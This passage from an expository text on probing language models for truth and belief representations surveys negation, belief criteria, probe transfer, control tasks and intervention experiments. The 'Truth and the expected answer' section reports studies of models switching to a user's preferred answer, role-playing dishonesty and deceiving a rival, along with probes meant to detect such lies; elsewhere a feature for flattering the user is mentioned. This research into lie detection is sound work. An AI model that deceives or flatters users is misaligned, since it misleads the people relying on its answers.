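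They also explain why an accurate probe may fail to report what a model believes. Suppose a man is always wrong about share prices. His niece asks him for a forecast, predicts the opposite and is always right. Her predictions depend entirely on what he tells her, but he believes the reverse and buys shares accordingly. Similarly, a probe trained on correct labels could extract accurate answers from the activations of a model that believes the opposite.

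### A second direction for negation

In 2024, Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler offered an explanation of why probes fail on negated statements, along with a repair. They proposed that truth changes the activations along two directions. In a simplified form, the activation vector for a statement is

a = m + t·g + t·s·h

where m is an average, t is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and s is +1 for ordinary statements and −1 for negated ones. The vector g is a general truth direction. The vector h is a direction along which truth has opposite effects in ordinary and negated statements.

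For ordinary statements, the difference between true and false is proportional to g + h. For negated ones it is proportional to g − h. A difference-of-means probe trained only on ordinary statements therefore uses the direction g + h, and the gap between its scores for true and false negated statements is proportional to

(g + h)·(g − h) = |g|² − |h|²

If h is longer than g, the probe labels true negated statements false and false ones true. If they are equally long, it does no better than chance on negated statements. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancels h and leaves g. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a classifier of this kind that labelled statements with 94% accuracy from the activations at layer 12 of Llama-3-8B.

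Poulis and colleagues found that the balance between the two directions changes from layer to layer. They measured each probe by its AUC, the probability that it gives a random true statement a higher score than a random false one. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the probe ranks every false statement above every true one. Between layers 4 and 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" were nearly perfect on new statements of the same form, but had an AUC close to 0 on negated ones. At layer 7, h accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth, and g for about 10%. At layer 12, the layer that Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about a third. In the middle layers g became the larger of the two, and probes trained on ordinary statements worked on negated ones too. The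 two directions seem to reflect a stage of processing at which the model has not yet fully combined "not" with the rest of the sentence.

This does not explain Levinstein and Herrmann's failures, because they probed the last layers of their model, where g should dominate. Part of the reason may be that their model, LLaMA 30b, is an early one. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that more capable models represent truth more consistently across negation.

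### Four conditions for a belief-like representation

With probes failing in such different ways, it was unclear what a successful one would have to do. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, proposed four conditions, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy requires that what the probe decodes is mostly true, for statements that the model has had every opportunity to learn. The reason for attributing beliefs to a model is to explain why it succeeds, and false beliefs would not explain that.
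- Coherence requires consistency. If the probe shows strong acceptance of "Paris is in France", it should show rejection of "Paris is not in France". It should also work on combinations of statements, and return the same answer for "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup".
- Uniformity requires that one method of decoding works across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. If the same direction marks truth for cities and falsehood for numbers, that counts as two methods.
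- Use requires the model to rely on the representation when it produces its output, which researchers test by changing the activations.

The list resembles Dennett's requirements for brain writing, which also had to be mostly consistent, extend to new sentences and affect what the system does. But Dennett's interpretationism starts with behaviour, whereas Herrmann and Levinstein start inside the network. They argue that a model's behaviour is almost entirely text, and that the usual ways of eliciting people's beliefs, such as offering bets, fail because a model has no evident interest in money. However, researchers can inspect and change everything inside the model.

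The accuracy condition seems to rule out a model that is wrong about most things. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that investigators have to start somewhere, just as someone learning an unknown language starts with sentences about rain rather than monetary policy. Once a probe works on easy statements, investigators can use it to look for false beliefs.

Uniformity is harder to defend as a condition for belief. Herrmann and Levinstein call it a pragmatic requirement and accept that a model might track truth piecemeal, in which case it would have beliefs in some sense but no single representation of truth. An intentional realist could reasonably object that whether a state is a belief should not depend on how easily researchers can find it. Herrmann and Levinstein thought the evidence at the time counted weakly against uniformity, because Marks and Tegmark had found different directions for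 ordinary and negated statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein also leave open whether beliefs must be stable over time, such as over a conversation.

### Do current models meet the conditions?

In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested language models against all four conditions. They trained linear probes both on the main vector that passes from layer to layer and on the outputs of single attention heads. Large models did well on accuracy and moderately well on coherence. Training on varied data produced truth directions that were consistent across domains, and steering the models along the probes' directions changed their behaviour. The results for single heads were particularly encouraging. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have propositional attitudes under some standard accounts of belief, such as minimal functionalism.

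Moderate coherence is a significant weakness, since a model whose activations mark both a statement and its negation as true has no clear belief about either. The result for uniformity also depends on how researchers test it. Suppose truth changes the activations along a direction d₁ for statements about cities and along a perpendicular direction d₂ for statements about medicine, with nothing in common between the two. A probe that uses d₁ + d₂ will still work on both, because

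(d₁ + d₂)·d₁ = |d₁|² and (d₁ + d₂)·d₂ = |d₂|²

A probe's success after training on several domains therefore does not show that the model represents truth the same way in each. A better test is to train the probe on one domain and evaluate it on others.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B using five kinds of true and false statements: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds and descriptions of ethical behaviour. Within each kind, the AUC was above 0.95, and a probe trained on any one kind worked well on the other four. This is probably the best evidence so far that a large model has something like a general truth direction, since definitions and descriptions of ethical behaviour share little vocabulary.

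Other researchers had concluded the opposite. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes in three smaller models transferred between sets of factual questions, but that most pairs of probes for different tasks had nearly perpendicular weights. Ying and colleagues show that the angle between two probes can be misleading. Suppose the activations of two units vary independently, with a variance of 1 for the first and 0.001 for the second. Probes with weights (1, 5) and (1, −5) point in almost opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.92, but their scores have a correlation of 0.95 because the second unit hardly varies. A measure of similarity that took such differences in variance into account predicted almost perfectly how well one probe would work on another's data, much better than the ordinary cosine did.

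### Harder, reworded and invented statements

Whereas Ying and colleagues varied the kind of truth, Poulis and colleagues varied the number of steps needed to work out whether a statement is true. One of their harder statements was "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on statements like this had an AUC of 0.82 on new ones. A probe trained on lists of only two cities, which the model can check one at a time without counting, had an AUC of 0.57 on the longer lists. The activations therefore contained a good deal of information about which of the harder statements were true, but in a form that the probe trained on two-city lists could barely detect.

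Surprisingly, a probe trained at layer 25 on sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" also transferred to statements about where cities are, including negated ones, with an average AUC of 0.96. Transfer was weak with two arithmetic steps unless the prompt began with a question such as "Is the following correct?", which raised the AUC to 0.96. Such a question also considerably changed the truth directions for simple facts. This suggests that a model processes a statement differently when it has to judge it, and that many probes have been trained on statements the model had no reason to judge. Poulis and colleagues only tested models with up to about 9 billion parameters, none of them designed for extended reasoning.

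A belief should also hold when the statement is reworded. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered statements without changing their meaning, by adding typing errors, translating them into French and Spanish, or rearranging them to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*. They trained new probes for each version, so a poor score could not be the result of training a probe only on the original wording. In ten models, true and false statements generally became harder to separate as the wording became less like ordinary text. The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, was the most sensitive, and one with 4 billion was hardly affected. Separation fell at about the same rate even for questions that a model answered correctly in their original form.

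These results count more against the idea that the models have stable beliefs than against the probes. When Haller and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B directly whether the altered statements were true, its answers deteriorated faster than the probes' results did. The model may have had trouble understanding the garbled sentences, as a person might, in which case the probes' weaker results were correct. Negation was an exception. Nonlinear probes trained on negated statements separated true from false as well as they did for the original statements, which suggests that Levinstein and Herrmann's probes had missed information that was there.

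Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, compared how sixteen models represent unfamiliar, invented statements, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates", and statements from well-known fiction, such as one placing SpongeBob's home town, Bikini Bottom, in the Pacific Ocean. They first trained a probe to separate true statements from everything else. Then they relabelled the invented statements as true, retrained the probe, and measured the share of actually true statements it no longer classified as true, which was as high as 32.7%. Relabelling familiar fiction had a much smaller effect.

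Dies and colleagues describe these changes as retractions of beliefs, but only the probe changed, while the model and its activations stayed the same. The experiment shows that invented statements produce activations similar to those for true ones, which makes sense if the model has no information about Norminsk either way. In a second test, they put 100 invented statements in the prompt and asked the model about real facts. The model stopped accepting up to 36.3% of the truths it had accepted before. Unlike the first test, this one measured a change in the model's answers, and it suggests that some of the model's judgements are easy to disturb.

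### Truth and the expected answer

Probes fail most clearly when a model has a reason to depart from its usual answer. Ying and colleagues asked models multiple-choice questions about science and mathematics, then asked again with a message from a user who claimed relevant expertise and preferred a particular answer. They treated a model's first answer as its belief and counted the model as lying if it switched to the user's answer. Probes trained on the five ordinary kinds of truth identified these lies barely better than chance, with an AUC of about 0.55.

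The switches could also be sincere changes of belief. Someone who hears from a mathematician that the answer is A may come to believe it, and a model that did the same would not be lying, so a probe would be right to find no sign of a lie. To tell a change of belief from a lie, an experimenter could remove the user's message and check whether the model still relied on answer A in later calculations.

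Ying and colleagues also told models to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. In this setting they counted true statements as lies, because the user expected false ones. A probe that detected only truth should get almost all of these labels backwards, with an AUC near 0, while one that detected only whether a statement met the user's expectations should have an AUC near 1. The probes trained on ordinary truths again scored about 0.55, so they did not reliably detect either. A probe trained on all the datasets together worked on all of them, but it could be combining several unrelated signals, as with cities and medicine.

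*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) offers an explanation based on a game in which the model is instructed to give a rival false answers. With an ally, the true answer is also the required one, so a probe trained on those cases can learn to detect either. Such probes detected the true answer in the model's middle layers even when the model was deceiving a rival, but gave reversed results in later layers. The same pattern occurs with negation, where the presence of "not" corresponds to dealing with a rival. A score below chance therefore does not mean that the model has lost the information about truth. The paper recommends training on both honest and deceptive cases where labelled examples exist.

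### What a character believes

All these probes were meant to detect what the model takes to be true, but a model that follows a story also has to track what the characters think. In Jamali and colleagues' story about the moved jar, for example, "The jar is on the table" is false, but Tom believes it.

*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) describes probes trained on single attention heads to predict whether a statement about such stories was true from the protagonist's point of view and, separately, whether it was true from the point of view of an "oracle" who knows everything that happened. Probes on many heads accurately predicted the oracle's view. Probes on most heads did no better than guessing about the protagonist's view, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were right more than 80% of the time. For some heads, a single probe could distinguish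 all four combinations, such as true for the oracle and false for the protagonist. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) reports that many heads in a model that processes video also carry information about the protagonist's view.

These experiments show that a model can keep a character's view separate from the facts of the story, as people must do to predict where Tom will look. The separation may be fragile. *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) probed models of different sizes and found that their representations of beliefs were sensitive to variations in the prompt.

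The "self" in the first paper's title refers to the oracle's view, which is what is true in the story. This differs from what the model takes to be true of the world, where the jar does not exist. Truth probes have trouble with this distinction too. Ying and colleagues' probes for empirical facts also accepted statements such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor". A reader can agree with that statement about the book without believing that the journey took place. To test whether a model's activations reflect this difference, an experimenter could put the same sentence in a novel and in a news report, and train a probe to tell the two cases apart without relying on the surrounding style.

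The way models store a character's belief may make this harder. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele et al., 2026) reports evidence that models store what a character believes and what is actually true in the same format, and that a separate mechanism selects the one a question asks about. The same seems to hold for fictional and counterfactual contexts. If so, a probe that finds "table" in the shared format has found where someone thinks the jar is. To know whether that someone is Tom, an investigator would also have to decode the selecting mechanism.

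## Which objections survive complete access to activations

Someone who probes a language model can record every unit, without noise, as often as they like. Neuroscientists have never had such data, and some objections to brain decoding do not apply to it. Most of the objections that matter for belief still apply because they do not depend on recording quality, and one of them is more serious for networks than for brains.

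| Objection to brain decoding | With complete access to a network | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A voxel averages over many neurons | Removed | Every unit has its own recorded value |
| Recordings are noisy | Removed | The same input gives the same activations, up to rounding |
| Most cells go unrecorded | Removed | Researchers can record them all |
| Earlier trials leave traces | Removed | Each run can start from the same state |
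| There are too few trials | Weakened | Statements are cheap, but separately trained networks are not |
| The system may be unable to read what the decoder reads | Weakened | The weights show what each component takes in |
| The decoder may track a correlate | Unchanged | The correlate is in the activations too |
| The experimenter supplies the labels | Almost unchanged | Methods that need no labels still need someone to name what they find |
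| The information may go unused | Unchanged by recording | Testing use usually requires changing the activations |
| Failure to decode does not show absence | Unchanged | The probe may be looking for the wrong format |
| A flexible decoder can find almost anything | Worse | The activations preserve the whole input |

### Problems with the recordings

In monkeys, fMRI missed information about face identity that single neurons carried, because each voxel averaged the activity of many neurons. This cannot happen in a neural network when each unit's activation is recorded separately. One statement also doesn't affect the activations recorded for the next unless the experimenter puts both in one prompt, so a probe cannot exploit the kind of choice history that Lages and Jaworska found in experiments on intention.

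Complete access to activations only partly solves the shortage of trials. Running a model twice on the same statement produces the same activations, so researchers need many different statements that vary widely. Additional networks are harder to obtain than new statements. A result about Llama-3.1-8B concerns one network, however many statements the researchers used, and Ramsey and colleagues' two small networks stored almost the same sentences in quite different weights.

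### What later layers can read

Ritchie and colleagues objected that a linear classifier's weighted sum need not match anything the brain computes. In a network, researchers can look up what the next component computes. Leaving aside a rescaling step, each component starts by multiplying the activation vector x by a matrix of weights W. If the activations shift by an amount c along a direction d, the result changes by

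W(x + cd) − Wx = cWd

If Wd is zero, the shift makes no difference to that component.

This would have settled the earlier example of two units, A = y + 3n and B = n, in which the rest of the system receives only B. The reading weights are (0, 1), and the label changes the activations along the direction (1, 0). Their dot product is 0 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 0, so anyone with the weights could tell that the system ignores the label, even though a decoder can recover it perfectly.

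The answer is seldom this clear in larger models. An attention head in Llama-3.1-8B reduces the 4,096 numbers it receives to three lists of 128, so it ignores at least 4,096 − 384 = 3,712 independent directions. But each layer has 32 heads, which can ignore different directions, and the small network that follows them has 14,336 units, more than enough to read all 4,096. The weights will therefore rarely show that the whole model ignores a truth direction, even when they show that one head does. If Wd is large, later steps may still cancel its effect.

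This is still better than assuming a linear reader, which most brain studies have to do. Researchers can at least rule out some routes by which a decoded signal might affect the output, and see where to intervene on the rest.

### Almost any labelling will fit

A linear probe has one weight for each of the d numbers in an activation vector, plus a constant, which makes d + 1 adjustable numbers. Suppose we want it to return +1 for every statement labelled "true" and −1 for every statement labelled "false". Each statement then gives one equation,

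w·xᵢ + b = yᵢ

where xᵢ is the activation vector for statement i and yᵢ is its label. With d + 1 statements, there are as many unknowns as equations. A solution exists for any labels at all, provided that the points are in general position, which here means that they do not all lie on one flat surface. In a plane, for example, a straight line can separate any three points however we label them, unless the three are in a row. It cannot always separate four. If opposite corners of a square have the same label, no line will do.

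At a width of 4,096, a linear probe can therefore fit any labelling of 4,097 statements, including a random one. Beyond that number, the share of labellings it can fit falls slowly. For N statements in general position and a width of d, the share equals the probability of getting at most d heads in N − 1 tosses of a fair coin. With 8,194 statements, it is exactly half. Azaria and Mitchell's training data contained 6,084 statements, and both of their models have a width of 4,096, so a linear probe could have fitted nearly every labelling of the whole collection, and the probe they used was more flexible than a linear one.

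Testing on held-out statements is still a good protection against overfitting, because memorising the training labels doesn't help a probe classify new statements. A probe that correctly classifies 800 of 1,000 new statements must have learned a pattern that extends beyond its training data.

Held-out statements no longer give a fair estimate of accuracy if researchers also use them to choose between probes. Suppose they train one probe on each of 32 layers, test them all on the same 100 statements and report the best result. Even if every probe performed at chance, independently of the others, the best would be right about 60% of the time. The effect is smaller in practice because probes on neighbouring layers are not independent. Researchers can avoid it by choosing the layer on one set of statements and reporting the accuracy on another.

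### Random labels as a check on the probe

A probe can also succeed on held-out data by memorising, if parts of the training examples recur there. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, showed how large this effect can be. They trained probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018, to identify each word's part of speech, using 45 labels. For a control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might be labelled a past-tense verb in every sentence.

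These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its label. On sentences outside the training set, a linear probe got 71.2% of the random labels right, and a probe with one hidden layer got 92.8%. Both got about 97% of real parts of speech right. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between a probe's score on real parts of speech and its score on random labels selectivity. It was 26.0 percentage points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the probe with a hidden layer, so the second probe's success on grammar was much weaker evidence about ELMo. Reducing its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered its score on the random labels to 80.6% and left its score on grammar almost unchanged.

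Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first-layer probes relied more on recognising individual words. A truth probe could likewise rely on the word "Paris" if most of the statements about Paris in its training data were true. To rule that out, researchers have to test the probe on cities, as well as sentences, that were not in its training data.

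Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to using selectivity to choose between probes. They point out that the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table, so preferring selective probes means preferring probes that are bad at memorising, although learning a language involves a good deal of memorising. They also object that the control task removes ambiguity, since "love" can be a noun or a verb in English but has only one random label.

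*Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48% on a control task with random labels. That score would make it the least selective of the probes compared, although other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels must come entirely from the probe. That assumption looks doubtful, because a word's random label depends only on which word it is, and the activations carry that information.

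These criticisms count against ranking probes by selectivity, but a control task is still a good way to find out how well a probe could have done by memorisation alone. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffled the labels between whole sequences, so recognising a symbol could not help. On a task involving parity, control probes stayed within 0.2 percentage points of the 50% baseline, while real probes were right at least 99.97% of the time.

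The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes high selectivity to indicate that the activations encode the property in question, but a probe can be highly selective while detecting a different property. For example, a probe that detected whether people widely believe a statement would be highly selective, because it would do well on true and false statements and badly on random labels, but it would not be detecting truth.

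### Activations keep everything in the input

Hewitt and Liang also warned that if activations preserve all the information in the input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that activations in the kind of model behind chatbots do preserve this information, because two different prompts almost never produce the same activations at the last token.

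The proof treats the distance between two prompts' activations as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first possibility by constructing weights that give the two prompts different activations. Randomly chosen starting weights therefore have zero probability of being in that set, and they show that ordinary training does not move the weights into it. The theorem does not cover models with weights rounded to a few values, but billions of comparisons in six real models found no two prompts with matching activations.

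An existing algorithm recovers the text by trying each possible first token until one reproduces the recorded activations, then repeating this for each later token. It requires the activations at every position. The last token's activations are enough in principle, but at the time nobody had an efficient method for using them alone. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) likewise treats recovery as having a single correct answer that is hard to compute.

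Pimentel and colleagues had already worked out what this means for probing, by assuming that no two activation vectors are alike. Let S be a sentence, R the model's activations for it, and T some property a probe might look for. Let I stand for mutual information, which measures how much one thing tells an ideal observer about another. Processing a sentence cannot add information about T, and if the sentence is recoverable from the activations, processing has not removed any either. So

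I(T; R) = I(T; S)

The activations contain exactly as much information about any property as the text does. A successful brain decoder at least shows that some information reached a certain area through noisy cells. In a network, we know the information is there before we train the probe. Baker and colleagues distinguish three senses of "represent". In the most permissive sense, a language model's activations represent everything about its input, including whether the number of letters is prime.

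A probe can still show how easy the information is to extract. Pimentel and colleagues recommend studying this, though they say it is hard to define. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes one measure, the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations, including the bits that describe the probe. Random labels take a long message even if a large probe eventually fits them all, because the probe itself takes many bits to describe.

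Linear truth probes have a good defence against the objection that the probe, not the model, supplies the knowledge needed to tell true statements from false ones. A linear probe on activations of width 4,096 has only 4,097 parameters, and if it was trained only on statements about cities, none of them can encode medical facts. If the probe still separates true medical statements from false ones, the information it uses to do so must come from the model. This defence is weaker for probes with large hidden layers and large training sets, which could learn some of the facts themselves.

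### Finding something that goes with truth

Even if a probe detects a property that the model represents, that property may not be truth. Suppose a test set contains 500 true statements, 475 of them widely believed, and 500 false ones, 25 of them widely believed. A probe that detects only popularity will classify 475 of each correctly, for an accuracy of 95%. Testing it on held-out statements doesn't help, because truth and popularity go together there too. Its answers differ from those of a perfect truth probe only on the 50 exceptions, which it always gets wrong.

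Researchers can collect more exceptions, such as common misconceptions and little-known facts, and report the accuracy on them separately. This works for detecting truth, but detecting what the model believes is harder because the model may share the misconception. A probe for belief and a probe for popularity should then both return "true". To tell the two probes apart, researchers need statements on which the model disagrees with most people, and a way to identify those statements without relying on the probe.

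*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) argues that a successful probe indicates that the activations encode some property correlated with the label, but cannot identify which property or how many such properties there are.

### Properties the network did not need

Ravichander and colleagues also tested whether networks encode only what is useful for their task. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one version of the training data, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the answer. They then trained a probe to tell past from present in other sentences. For one type of network, the probe was right 82.8% of the time, compared with 82.9% when the network had been trained on the same number of examples with mixed tenses.

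Much of the information about tense came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had been trained on other text. When the networks started with random vectors instead, accuracy was only about 63%, but still above chance and again nearly the same whether or not tense could help with the task.

A simpler experiment tested a property that was clearly useless for the task. A network had to say whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, either a or b. The researchers inserted a c at a random position later in half of the strings, regardless of the right answer. A probe could still detect the c well above chance. It did less well on networks with fewer units, which suggests that small networks have less room for irrelevant details. Modern language models are far wider than the networks in this experiment.

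Hu and colleagues cite the result as evidence that information can be decodable without having any effect. They note that in human vision, experimenters can decode an object's category from many parts of the visual system, but only some of these signals predict how people categorise it. They also cite later work showing that a probe's accuracy does not necessarily reflect how much the information matters to a model's behaviour.

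The result's implications for truth in language models are less clear. Ravichander and colleagues studied small networks with narrow tasks. A language model has to predict text of every kind, and knowing whether a statement is true must help with some of it, such as the next line of an encyclopedia. Truth is therefore unlikely to be as useless to a language model as the letter c was to those networks. But a property that is useful in general may play no part in producing a particular answer. For example, researchers trained a model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, and their probes could identify the contents of each square with an error rate of 1.7%. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, point out that a powerful probe might recover the moves from the activations and compute the board itself. The activations preserve the input, so the moves are always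 recoverable. Only experiments that change the activations can show whether the model also uses a representation of the board.

### Labels without an experimenter

The eliminativist's objection that a decoder can return only the labels someone gave it applies unchanged to probes. Some methods now need no labels. One is the sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rewrite activations as a short list of active features from a very large set. Goldstein and Levinstein think such methods partly answer the worry about unused information, because the features come from the model's own activations rather than from an outside classifier.

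Researchers must still name the features they find. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, discusses an autoencoder with 34 million features, trained on the activations of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Claude itself interpreted the features, and just under half seemed interpretable. One was active when the model flattered the user. Chalmers notes that someone can flatter without having the concept of flattery, so the label "sycophancy" may describe the model's behaviour rather than anything the model represents. Hu and colleagues add that a model's activations do not have a unique set of features. Two autoencoders trained separately on the same model may find different features, though the spaces these occupy are more stable.

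Goldstein and Levinstein also mention activation oracles, which are language models trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in plain English. Oracles aren't limited to a fixed list of labels, but they have the same problem as story decoders. Researchers therefore need to check how well an oracle answers when it is given the wrong activations.

Complete access to activations does not make a failure to find a property more conclusive. The information in the text is always in the activations, so a failed probe can show only that the information is not in a form the probe can read. For example, Poulis and colleagues' probe for two-city lists could barely sort statements about longer lists, though another linear probe separated them fairly well. If linear probes fail at every layer after training on plenty of varied examples, the model probably does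 not encode the property linearly, but it may encode it in some other way.

### Does perfect access make up for thin behaviour?

Goldstein and Levinstein mainly ask whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They find the behavioural evidence limited. A small change in wording can change a model's answer, and agents built on language models get their goals from the user's prompt and typically start each session without memories. They think the question is nonetheless easier for philosophers who, like Fodor, identify beliefs with inner representations, because "we have perfect internal access to LLMs". As researchers find out what the representations do, it should become clearer whether they are beliefs.

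Access to activations helps when behaviour fits two explanations. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a model whose answers keep changing might have stable beliefs but sometimes say something else. This is hard to distinguish from having no beliefs by looking only at the answers, but someone with the activations can check whether the same state persists while the answers change, and whether it affects anything else the model does. Dennett's art critic, who praises his son's paintings whatever he thinks of them, presents the same problem, but no one can inspect his brain to resolve it.

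But complete access to activations cannot make up for missing behaviour. Even for Fodor, a belief has to combine with desires to produce action. If a model's outputs do not amount to pursuing any goal, complete recordings may explain why, but they will not reveal desires it does not have. Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether representations can count as beliefs if they do not guide behaviour stably across prompts. They also consider a stricter requirement, that a model should mark sentences as true or false and use those marks in deciding what to write. They do not think the evidence settles whether current models meet it.

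Perfect access to a network's activations does not give researchers a perfect understanding of them. Jonas and Kording had perfect access to a microprocessor, and the usual neuroscience methods still picked out transistors that seemed to be specialised for *Donkey Kong*. Outside researchers also lack the weights of most leading commercial models. However, behavioural evidence can be richer than Goldstein and Levinstein suggest, because researchers can restart a model and test it in thousands of different situations, which they cannot do with a person.

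### What fixes the content of a state

Chalmers takes seriously the hope of reading beliefs from a complete description and asks what else it would require. He starts from a puzzle that the philosopher David Lewis set in 1974, which is how to work out what a man called Karl believes, wants and means from all the physical facts about him. Lewis did not regard this as a real-life task, because nobody has all the facts about Karl, but researchers come close to having all the facts about a language model. Chalmers proposes that they try to build a "thought logger", a system that takes such facts and lists the model's attitudes as they change. It might list, for instance, the goal of winning a chess game and the belief that a certain move has an 80% chance of achieving this.

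A list of active concepts would not be enough to identify a model's beliefs or goals. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model might be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans", and it might have either as a goal or merely be supposing it. Some probes have begun to recover whole propositions. Chalmers describes a system with separate probes for names, countries, and which name belongs with which country, which together can return "Greg lives in Italy". Such probes cover only relations that someone chose in advance, and Chalmers sees no obvious way to extend probing from belief-like states to goals.

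The deeper gap is between activations and content. Chalmers argues that researchers need a psychosemantic theory to bridge it, which would explain what makes an inner state mean what it does. No complete theory exists. Most candidates rely on one or both of two principles, that a state represents what it carries information about and that it represents what the system uses it to deal with. Probes test what information a state carries, and interventions test how the system uses it. Chalmers reports a widespread view that neither principle is enough alone, because the information principle works better for perception than for abstract concepts such as democracy, and the use principle often leaves several interpretations open.

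Many theories hold that content also depends on things outside the system. In Hilary Putnam's thought experiment, a distant planet has a liquid that looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition. A person there could be just like you on the inside, yet their word "water" would refer to the other liquid. If the same holds for networks, two models with identical weights and activations could represent different things, and researchers could not detect the difference by recording activations. Chalmers thinks this is manageable, because researchers can include facts about the environment or settle for descriptions such as "the clear liquid around here", which depend only on what is inside the system.

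One could object that scientists rarely wait for a complete theory of meaning. Newsome and colleagues didn't need one to conclude that cells in V5 represent motion, because the cells carried information about motion and the monkeys used it. Chalmers accepts that partial theories may be enough for some systems and some attitudes, and he expects work on AI to improve these theories. When the main theories give the same answer about a case, researchers can rely on it without knowing which theory is right.

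Theories of representation may disagree about whether a model represents truth or what people commonly say. Suppose a direction in a model's activations separates statements people commonly assert from ones they don't, and the model relies on it both to continue ordinary text and to answer factual questions. A theory based on what training selected for might imply that the direction represents what people tend to say, because training rewarded the model for predicting text. A theory based on use might imply that it represents truth, if the model treats the commonly asserted statements as facts when it plans and draws conclusions. Two researchers with the same complete recordings could therefore disagree about whether they had found the model's beliefs, and more recordings would not settle the disagreement.

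Chalmers avoids part of this dispute by counting any state that models the world or sets a goal as a "generalised" propositional attitude, so that even a thermostat has some. This is sensible for engineers, who can study what a model treats as fact without first deciding whether it has a mind. But it does not answer Churchland, who denied only that such states match what we ordinarily call beliefs.

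## Experiments that change a network's activations

A language model's activations preserve its whole input, so decoding a property from them cannot show that the model uses that property. Researchers can learn more by changing the activations while the model runs and measuring the effect on the output. Steering adds a chosen vector to the activations. Ablation removes part of them. For example, researchers can remove a direction v of length 1 from an activation vector h by subtracting the part of h that lies along v, which leaves h − (v·h)v. Patching copies activations from one run of the model into another.

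Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate patching with a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". Researchers store the activations of one component during that run. They then run the model on "The Colosseum is in", but give the component its stored activations. If the model now outputs "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably matters for recalling where landmarks are. Researchers can also patch a single direction v and leave the rest of the vector alone:

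h_patched = h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B)v

where h_A comes from the run about the Eiffel Tower and h_B from the run about the Colosseum.

Researchers have more control over a language model's activations than over a brain's. The current that Newsome and colleagues used activated whichever cells lay near the tip of the electrode. A monkey's answers also vary from trial to trial, so they needed many trials with and without the current. With a language model, a researcher can run the same prompt twice, once with a change and once without, and any difference in the output beyond rounding error comes from the change. The researcher can also choose which layer and which word in the prompt to change, and can use any vector to do it. This freedom can lead to errors, because some vectors are ones that no prompt would ever produce.

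### Deleting a property and measuring the damage

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether a model needs the properties that probes can decode from it. They studied BERT, an early language model from Google that learned by filling in missing words. They trained a linear probe to identify a property, such as each word's part of speech, and deleted the directions the probe relied on from BERT's activations. They repeated this with a new probe on what was left until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. Finally, they had BERT predict words from the stripped activations. With its activations intact, BERT got 94% of the words right, because they were visible in the input.

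Deleting directions does some damage whatever information they carry, so Elazar and colleagues also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison. The table shows four of the six properties they studied. BERT's vectors have 768 numbers, so at most 768 directions can be deleted.

| Property | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Directions deleted | Words right afterwards | Words right after random deletion |
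|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76% (11%) | 738 | 7% | 12% |
| Part of speech, 45 labels | 90% (13%) | 585 | 12% | 56% |
| Type of name, such as a person or place | 94% (86%) | 133 | 83% | 93% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% (59%) | 36 | 94% | 94% |

A probe could detect fairly well where phrases start, but deleting that information did not hurt BERT's performance. Deleting part of speech, which was about as easy to decode, hurt it severely. Across all six properties, the rank correlation between a probe's accuracy and the property's importance was about 0.09. Six properties are too few to rule out a relationship, but the phrase-boundary result is enough to refute the assumption that a model uses whatever a probe can decode. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in an earlier layer and no longer use them in the last one.

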